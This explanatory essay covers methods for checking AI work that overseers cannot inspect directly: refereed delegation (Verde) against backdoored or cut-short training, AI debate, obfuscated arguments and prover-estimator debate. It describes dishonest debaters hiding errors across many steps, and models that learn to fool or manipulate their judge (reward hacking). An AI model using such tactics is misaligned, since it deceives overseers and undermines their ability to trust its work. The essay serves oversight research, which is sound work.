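A customer who pays another company to train a model can't easily tell whether the company stopped early or planted a backdoor. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation was correct, but producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to this problem.

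Their system, Verde, searches in two phases. It first finds the training step at which two providers diverged. Hashing the state of a Llama model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so hashing it after each of a million steps would take nearly six months. The providers instead save a small number of checkpoints, say 20, and the referee compares all their hashes at once. The providers then rerun only the stretch where they diverged, again with 20 checkpoints, and so on. Five rounds are enough for a million steps. The reruns add up to

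1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + ...

of the original training, or just over 5 percent. With 100 checkpoints, the reruns take about 1 percent, but the providers need several terabytes of storage instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

In the second phase, Verde finds the first operation in that training step on which the providers differ, such as a matrix multiplication. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces where the input came from. The referee redoes the operation only if the providers agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. Redoing it takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

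However, two honest providers can get different results on different hardware. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001 exactly, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and different models of processor split them differently. A difference in the last digit changes the hash completely, so the referee would see a dispute even though nobody had cheated.

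Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. RepOps calculates different entries in parallel but always adds up the terms of a single entry in the same sequence. This leaves some of the processor's capacity unused, so programs take longer than with the standard software:

| Model | Processor | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
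|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Training the one-billion-parameter model with two providers therefore costs about 3.3 times as much as a single ordinary run on A100 processors, and about 9.5 times as much on T4 processors. This is expensive, but far cheaper than a cryptographic proof. The larger obstacle is that RepOps works only when each provider uses a single processor, while large models are trained on many at once. Arun and colleagues leave support for multiple processors to future work.

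Verde can show that a provider ran the specified model on the specified data, but not that the model's output is correct. *Refereed Learning* (2025) comes a little closer to checking correctness by having two competing parties, one of them honest, help a referee judge models that the referee can't inspect internally.

### When the steps are claims

Two agents that write a market analysis or handle a customer's complaint won't pass through the same states, even if both do the job well, so we can't find an error by comparing hashes. The agents can still argue about the result. In *AI debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges which is right.

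*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a large pull request. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The system that wrote the code traces the function to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library function. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up which version is installed, without reading the rest of the code.

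A debate is also a search for one wrong step. If each claim rests on two smaller ones, 20 rounds lead from the main claim to one of about a million basic claims. But the critic has to know which of the two smaller claims is false at each round, whereas in refereed delegation, comparing two hashes shows which half to search next.

### Arguments that are wrong in no findable place

A critic can be nearly certain that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all the steps are right is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 percent. Both debaters can therefore be 99 percent sure that the argument contains an error while being 99.5 percent sure that any given step is right.

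Barnes and Christiano (2020) named this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*. They ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build such an argument on purpose. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, repeating the process many times.

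Formal logic shows how a debater can hide the error in a false argument. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. A critic who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which claim is false. The debater can split both claims again using new statements, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the one false claim. A judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10 percent chance of finding it.

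The judge can't reject every argument like this, because honest arguments can look the same. An honest argument may also have 1,024 steps that must all be right, and a dishonest critic can say that one of them is surely wrong without saying which. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, a judge who checks a hundred steps will probably find no error. In one of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a basic claim to decide for the right side. They thought requiring that much confidence was probably unreasonable.

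The critic may also have a good reason for suspicion but find it hard to explain. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that an approach is needlessly messy because it looks unlike the hundreds of solutions they have seen, but can't turn that feeling into steps a layperson can check.

The overseer could replace half of the files in a failing codebase and run the system again, but there is no equivalent test for half of an argument.

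One way to avoid the problem is to have the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, but only if the argument is short enough. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust a longer argument only if checking random steps would expose a flaw. Random checks can do this if a false conclusion requires many errors. For example, if it requires errors in at least 10 percent of the steps, 22 random checks have a 90 percent chance of finding one.

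### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The *prover* gives an answer and divides it into smaller claims. The *estimator* only says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim for which it thinks the estimate is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that claim further. At the end, a person judges one basic claim, and the prover receives

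a × (v − p),

where p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 otherwise, and a is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". The estimator loses the same amount.

The prover can also earn rewards along the way by exposing inconsistent estimates. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being true, and the prover says this is too low. The prover then splits the claim into two that together establish it, and the estimator treats them as independent and gives each a 95 percent chance. These figures imply about a 90 percent chance for the original claim, so the prover gains from the difference.

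These rules remove most of the reward for obfuscation. If one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the estimate is off by one point, and the reward almost vanishes. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument without anyone finding the false claim. An overseer then knows whether to accept the work, but not which step to repair.

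But a dishonest estimator can attack a sound argument in the same way, by casting a little doubt on every claim. An honest prover is safe only if the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose two thirds of published studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be flawed to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead needs all of 1,000 claims to be true, a single error overturns it, so ρ is 1,000.

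For an argument d levels deep, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- A prover that answers honestly, has a stable argument and knows the answer to every claim in it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to about s/ρ^(d+1), where s is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly.

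A prover that lies on a fifth of the questions therefore loses about a fifth of the reward. The second result holds even when the argument is unstable, so instability can cause the overseer to reject correct work but shouldn't cause it to reward incorrect work.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator may need much more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q claims per level, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a good enough estimator exists but not that training will produce one. The paper reports no experiments. Its July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem, which defined stability differently.

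### Checking a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument, with a guarantee for every individual question. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The critic first calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, favoring the more influential ones, and the debate continues on that claim.

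In the example with the studies, if the prover says that two thirds support the drug but most don't, at least a quarter of the supposedly supportive studies must be misreported, so a random choice among them finds a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If the argument has three such levels, one debate reaches a false basic claim at least one time in 64, and about 190 debates give a 95 percent chance of reaching one. With 99 studies or claims at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this method ends with a specific claim that the judge has found to be false.

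Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the judge only answers yes-or-no questions about basic claims. In general, the number of answers needed is on the order of ρ^d. The overseer of a large codebase most wants to check that none of its 1,000 files is faulty. One faulty file makes that claim false, so ρ is 1,000. If the judge can assess only one file at a time, any method that is right at least 90 percent of the time needs at least 800 assessments, including those the critic uses for its own search. An end-to-end search needs only ten tests to find a single faulty file because each test covers hundreds of files at once.

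### Experiments with real judges

These proofs treat the judge's answers as correct, but real judges make mistakes that debaters can exploit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85 to 90.40 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, although the drop could be due to chance. Such figures can mislead because a judge may have known the answer before the debate began. The researchers therefore also accounted for the judges' earlier beliefs and concluded that debate helps people correct their mistakes but doesn't do the same for weaker AI models.

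Debate can also supply the reward when a weaker model trains a stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate works better than having the judge assess an answer alone or hear from a single adviser. The paper also cites earlier work on four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen. But success declined in all four as the overseen system became stronger.

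A model in training may learn to fool the judge instead of solving the problem, a form of *reward hacking*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate on mathematics problems made this less common. However, debate training took more steps, and accuracy levelled off below what a model can reach by training on verified answers. The researchers still expect debaters to end up manipulating the judge unless additional rules restrain them. They caution that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so a person judging a far more capable system might be misled in ways that the experiment couldn't reveal.
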